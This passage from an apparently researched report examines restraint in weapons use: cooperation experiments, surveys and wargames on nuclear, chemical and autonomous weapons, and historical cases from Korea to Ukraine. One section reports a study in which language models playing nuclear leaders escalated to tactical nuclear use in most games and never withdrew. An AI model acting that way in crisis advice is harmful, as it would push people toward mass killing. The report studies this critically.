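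After about 50 rounds, the 96 participants in the first experiment played one-off games with anonymous partners who could not pay them back later. Those from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous, even when dividing money with someone who had no say, so they can't have been hoping for something in return. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that people from the cooperative environment had slightly less money at this point, so feeling richer can't explain their generosity. In a second experiment, with 122 participants, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards others.

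The result supports the idea that compliance can outlast the enforcement that produced it, but the one-off games came straight after the repeated ones, in the same session. Peysakhovich and Rand did not test whether the habit lasted until the next day, let alone for years. The experiment also compares two environments with each other, so part of the difference may come from people learning to be selfish in the harsher one. If states behave similarly, a few years of racing could leave officials less willing to cooperate even after cooperation becomes advantageous.

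The effect was much smaller among people who did well on a test of whether they think past their first, intuitive answer. This is a reason to doubt that it applies to weapons policy, where decisions usually pass through committees and reviews. But governments also build habits into their manuals, budgets and training, which a laboratory session can't reproduce.

### How large a minority can overturn a norm

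In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment with online groups whose members earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, participants planted by the researchers kept insisting on another. The group switched when these participants made up about a quarter of its members. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with the 51 per cent that standard economic theory would require.

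In the naming experiment, a committed minority of about a quarter of the players could change the name the group used, but that figure is a poor guide to how many states it would take to break a weapons norm. The players only wanted to match each other, since no name was better than any other, and the minority never gave in. A state that breaks a weapons ban may gain from doing so whether or not others follow, and it may do so in secret, so that nobody sees the minority growing.

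Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied norms that outlive their usefulness. They put 1,020 people into 54 groups, mostly of 20. In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid more at first, so it became the norm. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which grew with the share of the group that had chosen the other colour. One player after another then began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching, but the first to switch still had to pay the highest penalties.

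In their model, the share of the group that must switch before everyone else has a reason to follow is

$$f = 0.5-0.5\,\frac{b}{p},$$

where $b$ is the extra reward for the preferred colour and $p$ is the largest possible penalty. If $b$ is 14 per cent of $p$, the share is 43 per cent. If $b$ is 40 per cent of $p$, it is 30 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue without outside help only when this share was below about 35 per cent, and the model was right for 96 per cent of groups. This isn't the same quantity as Centola's quarter, because these players chose for themselves and paid for their own mistakes.

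When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and stayed with the harmful norm. Groups were more likely to abandon the norm when they shared an understanding of what they would gain.

The same pressure could protect a good norm. Governments might keep observing a weapons ban even after many privately want the weapon, because none wants to break the ban first. In the experiment, though, every mismatch brought an immediate penalty, so the result applies better to open use or testing than to secret laboratory work.

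### Delay in the laboratory and in the models

The models predict that delay hurts cooperation, and Friedman and Oprea's results support this for slow responses to cheating. The experiments on delayed benefits are a much weaker test of it, because their delays were either too short or confounded with another factor. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, waiting seven weeks for €45 should reduce its value by only about 60 cents. The models would therefore predict a weak effect, and finding one doesn't show that people will wait patiently for ten years.

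People were also less selfish than the simplest models assume. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that groups with an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, but they bought about 80. Most of Hauser's players left enough for strangers who could never return the favor. In terms of the earlier inequality, many people seem to feel some internal penalty for behaving badly. Disaster still followed in both experiments, because a few greedy players, or a modest shortfall from each player, was enough to cause it.

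## Survey experiments and wargames on nuclear, chemical and autonomous weapons

In laboratory experiments, many people gave up a little money for strangers. Surveys can test restraint at much higher, though hypothetical, stakes by asking whether people would accept the deaths of thousands of soldiers rather than use a forbidden weapon.

Someone who has internalised a norm against nuclear weapons should reject them even when they work better than the alternatives and the enemy cannot retaliate. To test whether people do, researchers randomly assign them different versions of the same story. If support for a nuclear strike is much higher in versions where the strike is more effective, many people must be weighing results instead of following a rule.

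A survey experiment can rule out a nuclear taboo more easily than it can confirm one. Respondents who choose a nuclear strike don't find it unthinkable, at least in a survey, but those who reject it may have judged only that it kills too many people for what it achieves. They could reach that view without any special norm against nuclear weapons.

### When the nuclear weapon works better

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, told a sample of Americans that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, and the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the scenario. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike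 when both were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work.

Americans who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That harm is distant. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a harm 20 years away counts for only 12 per cent of its full weight, so it may have little influence on decisions in a war that is going badly now. But the fear also presupposes a norm, since a precedent is dangerous only if other governments hold back partly because everyone else does.

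### Hiroshima moved to Iran

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 2015 only 46 per cent thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Some scholars saw the decline as a sign of a nuclear taboo. Sagan and Valentino doubted this, because Japan had since become an ally and poll respondents never had to choose between the bomb and an invasion.

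Their *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) moved that choice to an imaginary modern war. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news article, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the article, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. The president can press on to Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

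| Strike offered as the alternative to the ground war | Share who preferred the strike |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

The two strikes that kill 100,000 people differ only in the weapon, and support was about 11 points lower for the nuclear one. Raising the death toll to 2 million lowered support by another 8 points. Norms against nuclear weapons and against killing civilians may both have reduced support, but only slightly.

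Just over 59 per cent said they would approve of each of the two nuclear strikes if the president ordered it. At least a tenth of respondents would therefore have backed a strike that killed 2 million people even though they would not have chosen it themselves. Voters may be less likely to punish a leader for breaking the norm than their own preferences suggest.

### Other countries and chemical weapons

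*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In every country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, although support fell as more civilians died. Israelis were the most willing to use them, the British were the least, and the French and Americans were about equally willing. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* points out that the Israeli sample included Arab citizens, who tend to be more reluctant to use force. A sample of Jewish Israelis alone might have been more willing.

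Russians seem more reluctant. *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?* (Smetana and Onderco 2023) found that most of the Russians surveyed disapproved of using nuclear weapons in a war with NATO. But NATO could strike back, so their answers don't show whether they were following a norm or feared retaliation.

Chemical weapons are much less destructive than nuclear ones, so the scale of the killing can't fully explain an aversion to them. Smetana and Vranka (2021), in *How Moral Foundations Shape Public Approval of Nuclear, Chemical, and Conventional Strikes*, found that Americans were less willing to approve of chemical or nuclear strikes than of conventional ones. This suggests that people care about the type of weapon itself, as a norm against chemical weapons would require.

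### A price in soldiers' lives

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) comes close to measuring how many soldiers people would sacrifice to keep the norm against nuclear use. In its autumn 2024 survey, each of 2,957 American adults received one of 14 versions of the Iran story. The number of American soldiers who would die without a nuclear strike ranged from 100 to 40,000, though some versions gave no number and mentioned only political trouble at home. In most versions, a strike would save all of the soldiers.

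When the story gave no number, about one person in seven chose the strike, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. When 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth did. At 40,000 soldiers, support reached 50 per cent for the smaller strike and 35.9 per cent for the larger one. (Each version had only about 200 respondents, so the 50 per cent could easily have been 43 or 57.)

Support was lower in 2024 than in 2015, but this doesn't show that the norm has grown stronger, because the two samples may not be comparable. The 2024 respondents came from an online panel that recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

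The half of respondents who rejected a nuclear strike to save 40,000 soldiers did not necessarily hold a taboo either. The strike would have killed 100,000 civilians, so anyone who valued civilians' and soldiers' lives equally would have rejected it. A better test would be a nuclear strike that killed fewer people than the ground war.

Many respondents did not calculate consistently, though. In one version, the strike cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another from 8,000 to zero. It saved 8,000 soldiers in both, but fewer people supported it when 12,000 would still die.

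The order in which respondents saw the options also affected their choices. Half first chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike killing 100,000, and the other half between the ground war and a nuclear strike killing 2 million. Later, everyone chose among all three options, and 40.0 per cent of those who had started with the larger strike chose a nuclear attack, compared with 32.2 per cent of those who had started with the smaller one. Nearly one in five of the people who had rejected the larger strike now accepted the smaller one, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain".

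This doesn't fit either of March and Olsen's two logics very well. People who follow a rule against nuclear weapons should not abandon it because a worse option appears, and people who weigh consequences should not change their minds when the consequences stay the same. The effect means that a government official who drafts the list of options can weaken restraint without arguing against the norm.

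### Whether to believe the answers

In 2020, Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from the Iran survey and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The original survey forced people to choose between killing civilians and losing more troops, according to UMass Amherst. Carpenter and Montgomery found that asking people about law and ethics beforehand lowered support for attacking the city. They conclude that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong and that a majority would probably oppose it in real life.

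In a real crisis, people would hear about more options than the two in a mock article. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* predicts that foreign policy experts would speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested a nuclear strike, whereas the generals in the mock article about Iran gave no advice. But people would also see soldiers' coffins on television, which might make them more willing to support a strike. A norm that works only when someone mentions it is weaker than a taboo, but it can still restrain a government whose procedures ensure that someone mentions it.

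Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. Their own experiment used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Sagan and Valentino agree that a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, but they think this limitation makes people less willing to support using the bomb than they would be in war. The bias could therefore run in either direction.

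The Iran scenarios are also limited as evidence about technology races, because they describe an open attack with an immediate benefit. They don't test whether people would tolerate a secret programme that nobody would discover for ten years.

### When morality favours the bomb

Respondents gave moral reasons both for and against a nuclear strike. Many opponents in the 2024 survey said that soldiers had accepted the risk of dying and civilians had not, while some supporters felt a duty to protect their own troops. Women supported the strike more often than men whenever the story gave a number for American deaths, but less often when it gave none. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* suggests that women cared more about protecting the soldiers.

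Others supported a strike as punishment. In the 2015 survey, most supporters of a nuclear strike said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility for it because they had not overthrown their government, according to Stanford News. In 2024, people who held at least five of eight attitudes the researchers classed as punitive, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held none or one. Punitive attitudes explained most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among the most punitive respondents the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 per cent.

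The eight attitudes also overlap with authoritarianism and traditional morality, so it is debatable whether all of them are punitive. Still, the results complicate the earlier inequality, in which guilt about breaking a norm always favours restraint. A leader may also feel guilty about *not* using a weapon that could save soldiers, and guilt then restrains the leader only to the extent that the first feeling is stronger. A norm against a weapon therefore has to outweigh other moral convictions as well as material interests.

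### What officials did in wargames

Leaders, rather than voters, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises. These players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

Pauly considers five possible reasons for restraint: deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics. Only ethics clearly requires an internalised norm. A player who worries about reputation is calculating consequences, but those consequences depend on a norm that other people hold. A norm can therefore restrain officials who don't believe in it, as long as they expect others to find out what they did and judge them by it.

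The difference between the officials and the public may also come from the design of the exercises. Respondents to the Iran survey read how many people a strike would kill and how many soldiers it would save. Wargame players don't know the outcome in advance, and must plan for an enemy who keeps fighting, allies who object and a next move. They also have to defend their choices to colleagues, while a survey respondent answers alone in a few minutes. Perhaps ordinary people would hold back too if they had to spend a day arguing about the decision.

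Wargame players may take more risks than they would in office because no lives are at stake, or fewer because colleagues are watching. The historical record of non-use is better evidence of what leaders do when the danger is real.

### Autonomous weapons

The norm against autonomous weapons is much younger, and public opposition to them depends heavily on circumstances. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, ran two experiments with representative samples of Americans. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more supportive of using the weapons when this would protect American troops.

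If people accept a weapon because a rival may be building it, a false rumour could start a race. Better verification could help by giving people a reason to stop believing the rumour.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested several reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons made more mistakes than human-controlled ones. They found only limited evidence that people opposed the weapons because they thought killing by machine violates human dignity.

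If people oppose autonomous weapons mainly because they hit the wrong targets, an army can overcome that opposition by making the weapons more accurate, or by claiming that it has. People who object on grounds of dignity would still object however accurate the weapons became, but they seem to be less common. Campaigners for a treaty may therefore have more public support now than they will when the technology is better.

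### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also begun to simulate nuclear crises without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating.

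The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. If each side had independently used one in 78 per cent of games, the share would still have been 95 per cent. A rate of 78 per cent is very high, but the share of games may make each model look more aggressive than it was.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games with no fixed end than in games with a deadline. Students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment behaved similarly, mostly defecting in the last few seconds. A single rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret because it depends on how the researcher sets up the game.

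These results are evidence about the models, but very weak evidence about human leaders. A model doesn't risk losing a city or have to answer to voters or generals. Its training text includes novels and strategy books, which may describe nuclear war far more vividly than uneventful years. The 21 games are also not equivalent to 21 crises between different leaders, because the same three models made all the choices. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis to national-security experts and language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose. The models' behaviour would matter directly if governments relied on them for advice in a crisis.

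### How much internalisation, and in whom

The 2015 Iran survey suggests that the share of Americans who have internalised a norm specifically against nuclear weapons could be anywhere from very small to a little under half. About 44 per cent rejected the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, so no more than that can have considered nuclear use forbidden whatever the stakes. But 33 per cent of a comparable group rejected the conventional strike, perhaps because they objected to killing civilians with any weapon. The nuclear weapon itself therefore made the difference for about 11 per cent, and some of them may have been worried about precedent.

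Officials in the wargames show more restraint than the public does in surveys, but their motive is less certain. Their restraint also matters more, because Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to stop a president who wants to use nuclear weapons. Since officials come from the same public, their caution must owe a good deal to how governments select and train them, or to the job itself. A leader who replaced experienced advisers with people chosen for loyalty could remove much of that caution within one term.

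## Case histories of weapons held but not used

Since 1945, leaders have sometimes had a forbidden weapon at hand while their soldiers were losing, which tests their restraint harder than any wargame.

Everyone would learn of a nuclear strike almost at once, but leaders rarely have a serious reason to order one, so a norm against nuclear use can go decades without a test. Suppose governments have faced five serious temptations since 1945, each with a one in five chance of nuclear use. The chance that none of them led to nuclear use would still be about one in three. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the norm works, and the reasons leaders gave in private are better evidence.

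Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other once each could destroy the other. It doesn't easily explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, used minutes, memoirs and interviews to find out why. She argues that if only material interests mattered, officials should have discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation. If there was a taboo, they should also have mentioned it, either because breaking it would be politically damaging or because they thought nuclear use was simply wrong.

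No taboo against using nuclear weapons existed in 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon, and the few officials with doubts had to make the case against using it.

### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Five years later, President Truman's advisers were much less comfortable with the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, had practical reasons for not using it in Korea. They saw few good targets there, the United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe, and they thought that using the bomb without winning the war would make it less of a deterrent afterwards. The State Department worried about opinion abroad. One official warned that even if an atomic attack achieved no more than conventional bombing, the world would see "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

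Truman seems to have had objections of his own. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled that an air force general had dropped the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. The general reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. But in April 1951 the commander in Korea received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea.

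The practical objections may have come partly from the norm. Officers who wanted to use the bomb saw far more targets than those who didn't. A research group found many large targets in March 1951, but it also found that almost no troops had trained to use nuclear weapons on a battlefield. Tannenwald traces the lack of training partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, which had slowed planning before the war. Moral reluctance could therefore appear in written records as a purely practical objection.

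President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, thought small atomic weapons could end the Korean War cheaply. The American stockpile had by then grown to 1,187 bombs, from 250 in 1949. That March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted at the same meeting that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb for the time being.

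This is good evidence that the norm discouraged nuclear use, because both men resented it and were speaking in private. It is much weaker evidence that the norm would have been enough to prevent nuclear use. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted armistice terms a few weeks later, before the plan was due to take effect. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and allowed more time, but she also credits luck.

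Many officials of the 1950s expected the inhibition against using nuclear weapons to fade. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The inhibition lasted, and Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes much of this to anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and states without the bomb, which kept up the pressure despite American resistance. Her account counts against the realist claim that powerful states set the norms, though she accepts that the superpowers' later stalemate helped.

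### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a harder test because the United States had thousands of warheads and lost to a country that had none. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that small nuclear weapons might have destroyed ports, bridges and railways and killed fewer people than the war did. He recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them.

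Fear of a wider war played a part. Officials worried that nuclear use would bring China in, and that beating China might require more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs rated this risk lower than the politicians did, and they told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance. Estimates of escalation were too uncertain to settle the matter, so officials' convictions had more influence. McNamara said in November 1964 that he couldn't imagine a case in which the government would consider nuclear weapons. He and Rusk both privately opposed using them first, which contradicted official American policy in Europe.

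In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on why officials object to nuclear weapons. He described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed all of them. They can't have been objecting to blast or radiation at the target, so they must have been objecting to the nuclear explosion itself. It isn't clear from Cohen's account whether they thought it wrong or only politically disastrous, and he gave that account years later as a frustrated enthusiast.

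In early 1968 General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the siege of Khe Sanh. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours still caused an outcry. The episode is consistent with a norm that made even studying nuclear use politically risky, although officers were still willing to do it.

President Nixon had few scruples of this kind. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draw up a plan called Duck Hook for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on mountain passes along its supply route. Nixon cancelled it after large anti-war protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks he overstated this. She sees little reason to doubt that Nixon would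 have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept it secret, as he did for a time with the bombing of Cambodia. If she is right, Nixon held back partly because he could not hide a nuclear explosion, and he might have broken a norm against secret development.

### The Gulf War of 1991

By 1991 American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons against Iraq. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly 1,000 of them, and there were targets in the desert far from any city. President Bush nevertheless decided in December 1990 that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear use that "we just don't do things like that". In public the administration kept its intentions vague to frighten Saddam Hussein.

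The case is a weak test of the norm, however, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary not even to think about using them. But his memoirs describe a study he commissioned, which found that damaging a single dispersed Iraqi division would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma had pushed it to develop them. This may be true, but an army would want accurate conventional weapons even without the stigma.

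A country that refrains from using one class of weapon may still cause harm by other means. The American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives against Iraq, and officers compared their blast to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition's bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems also contributed to many civilian deaths from disease. Tannenwald suggests that attention to nuclear weapons made these methods easier to accept.

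### A taboo or a tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul agrees that deterrence can't explain the whole record, but he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010) he points out that a taboo should prevent people from even discussing a breach, whereas nuclear states have plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in many crises. He calls non-use a tradition, which leaders could abandon if circumstances changed enough. They deterred themselves because they saw how horrifying a nuclear attack would be and concluded that it would ruin their country's reputation.

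| War | What deterrence or lack of military use can explain | What they leave over |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Scarce bombs at first, disputed targets, fear of a wider war | Eisenhower's complaints about a "tabu" once bombs were plentiful |
| Vietnam | Fear that China would enter the war | The planners' rejection of nuclear devices with conventional effects |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain won without nuclear weapons | Little sign that ministers ever took the option seriously |
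| Gulf, 1991 | Iraq was losing to conventional forces | The decision not to answer even a chemical attack with nuclear weapons |

Vietnam is the best case for telling the explanations apart, because the enemy couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, there were targets for them, and the United States was losing. Concern for reputation alone can explain Nixon's restraint in Vietnam and Eisenhower's in Korea. It explains McNamara and Rusk less well, because they seem to have thought nuclear use was wrong whatever others thought. Paul's term "tradition" is therefore a safer description of the whole record, though Tannenwald's "taboo" fits some of the officials involved. Tannenwald says that the prohibition was not yet fully robust and that some governments may respect it only because others believe in it.

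Some states have fought nuclear powers without having nuclear weapons themselves, which is also indirect evidence. China (before its first nuclear test in 1964), North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all did so. Tannenwald suggests that they may have counted on the norm to protect them. They may equally have thought that their opponents had no good military use for the bomb.

### How gas became disreputable

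The norm against using chemical weapons is older than the one against using nuclear weapons, and it has been broken far more often. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces the stigma to the Hague declaration of 1899, which banned gas shells before armies relied on them. Most delegates thought they were giving up very little. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed the ban because he saw no logic in forbidding gas while allowing torpedoes to drown a ship's crew.

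Price argues that the ban mattered because it came before the weapon. People often get used to a new weapon after the initial shock, but when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, its opponents could point to an existing rule. German officials had to argue that the rule covered only projectiles, not gas released from cylinders. The rule didn't stop other armies from using gas. Britain was using it five months later, and even this fast reply in kind did not restore restraint.

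Price finds that supporters of gas warfare helped to stigmatise it. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare officers played up the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. The public came to see gas as uniquely dreadful, although it had caused only a small share of the war's deaths. In 1922 diplomats in Washington drafted a ban that described gas as already condemned by the civilised world. That treaty never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the language.

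The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. The pattern of use that followed looks a lot like deterrence. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks and didn't use them against each other on the battlefield. The nuclear record is different, because after 1945 the United States held back even from enemies that could not reply in kind. Deterrence doesn't explain every chemical case either. Late in the Second World War, the United States refrained from using gas on Japanese island garrisons, although Japan had little ability to respond.

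Winston Churchill's position in 1944 resembled Eisenhower's in 1953. He asked his staff to study a gas attack on Germany, and complained that it was absurd to consider morality when everyone had used gas in the previous war. His military advisers opposed the idea on practical grounds, and he gave way.

### Legro's comparison of gas, submarines and bombing

In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) tested whether stronger norms produced more restraint in the Second World War by comparing the rules on gas, submarine attacks against merchant ships and the bombing of cities. He judged a norm's strength separately from behaviour, by how precise the rule was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it.

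By these standards the submarine rule was the strongest. It required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship, and dozens of states had accepted it by 1939. But a German submarine torpedoed a passenger liner without warning on the day Britain declared war, and within months Germany had dropped most of its restrictions on submarine attacks. The rule on bombing was the weakest, since governments had never agreed on a treaty, yet Britain and Germany largely avoided bombing each other's cities until 1940. Neither country used gas in battle during the war.

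Legro found a better explanation in organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how it should fight. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, so it pressed for freedom to sink merchant ships. Britain's Royal Navy centred its plans on battleships and was much less interested in using submarines against trade. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland and pushed for it once the war went badly. No major army had made gas central to its way of fighting, and many officers disliked a weapon that burdened their own troops with masks and contaminated ground they wanted to cross.

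The comparison is persuasive about submarines, where a clear and widely accepted rule failed to restrain a service that had planned to break it. It is less decisive about gas, because Price objects that the norm may be one reason armies never built their plans around gas, much as Truman's reluctance slowed nuclear planning before Korea. If so, the two explanations are hard to separate, and both rely heavily on evidence from one war.

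Military culture also differs from a norm that officials believe in. An army that neglects a weapon for decades because it prefers tanks can still take it up when a new general sees a use for it. The May 1953 plan to open an attack on China with mustard gas suggests that American restraint in the Second World War had not become a settled conviction. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975.

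### Late and uneven punishment

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and later added nerve agents. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in March 1984. Iraq had no reason to expect the sanctions that followed more than six years later over its invasion of Kuwait. Its attacks grew bolder, and in March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

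In Syria the response was sometimes much faster.

| Attack | What investigators reported | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | The UN confirmed the nerve agent sarin in September 2013, without naming the attacker | The United States threatened strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government in October 2017 | The United States fired missiles at an airbase within three days |
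| Douma, April 2018 | The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023 | The United States, Britain and France launched strikes within a week |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. After the Ghouta attack, Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces later used chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no treaty could ban its possession. The missile strike of 2017 came quickly but did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later. A quick penalty makes little difference if it is small and the government is fighting for survival.

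Governments have also been selective about which attacks to pursue. War on the Rocks contrasts the OPCW's prompt inspection after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with its passivity over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. Sudan even gained a seat on the OPCW's executive council. The difference is partly procedural, since the OPCW largely depends on its member states to request action. But a government considering using gas against people with few powerful allies could reasonably conclude that it would go unpunished.

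The evidence that all this has eroded the norm is mixed. Compliance clearly suffered, as Iraq and then Syria used gas repeatedly. But criticism and formal commitment did not collapse. Governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention less than five years after Halabja, and 193 states now belong to it. The treaty was not simply a reaction to Iraq, since the end of the Cold War also made it easier to negotiate. Syria denied its attacks instead of defending them, which suggests that it still expected to suffer for admitting them. Weak punishment therefore seems to have damaged the restraint of governments already at war more than it damaged the belief that gas is illegitimate.

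The breaches in Ukraine are less dramatic and harder to attribute. In reports of November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected near the front contained CS, a type of tear gas. The convention allows police to use CS but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say in these reports who had used it, because its mandate for the visits did not include assigning blame. Statement, a news outlet, goes further and reports as fact that Russian forces have used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies breaking the convention.

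Tear gas rarely kills by itself, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. Its use could also gradually weaken the norm, because each use seems too minor to justify a major response, and soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from a deadlier gas.

### Russian nuclear threats since 2022

The nuclear norm has faced its most serious recent test in the same war. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks most of them were frightening allusions to Russia's arsenal, or symbolic gestures with no change in the readiness of its forces, rather than real threats. He makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson. Public and secret evidence at the time indicated that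 Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of short-range nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainian advance.

No Kremlin minutes show why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. As in Vietnam, the country under attack could not retaliate in kind, but NATO might have joined the war, and a few small nuclear weapons might not have stopped scattered Ukrainian units. In October 2022, President Putin claimed that Russia had only hinted at nuclear use in response to Western statements. He backed away after a harsh international reaction, so he probably saw some harm in seeming ready to break the norm. This does not establish whether Russian leaders share the taboo, a question Tannenwald raised in *Foreign Policy* during the war. She judged that the threats were probably meant more to deter NATO than to prepare for nuclear use.

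Scholars disagree about how the threats have affected the nuclear taboo. CISAC's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* states the pessimistic view in its title. The political scientist Lauren Sukin argues in World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* that the taboo is against using nuclear weapons, so a threat can't violate it. In 2026, after the New START treaty expired, IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* described the taboo as "fast diminishing" because of explicit threats by world leaders.

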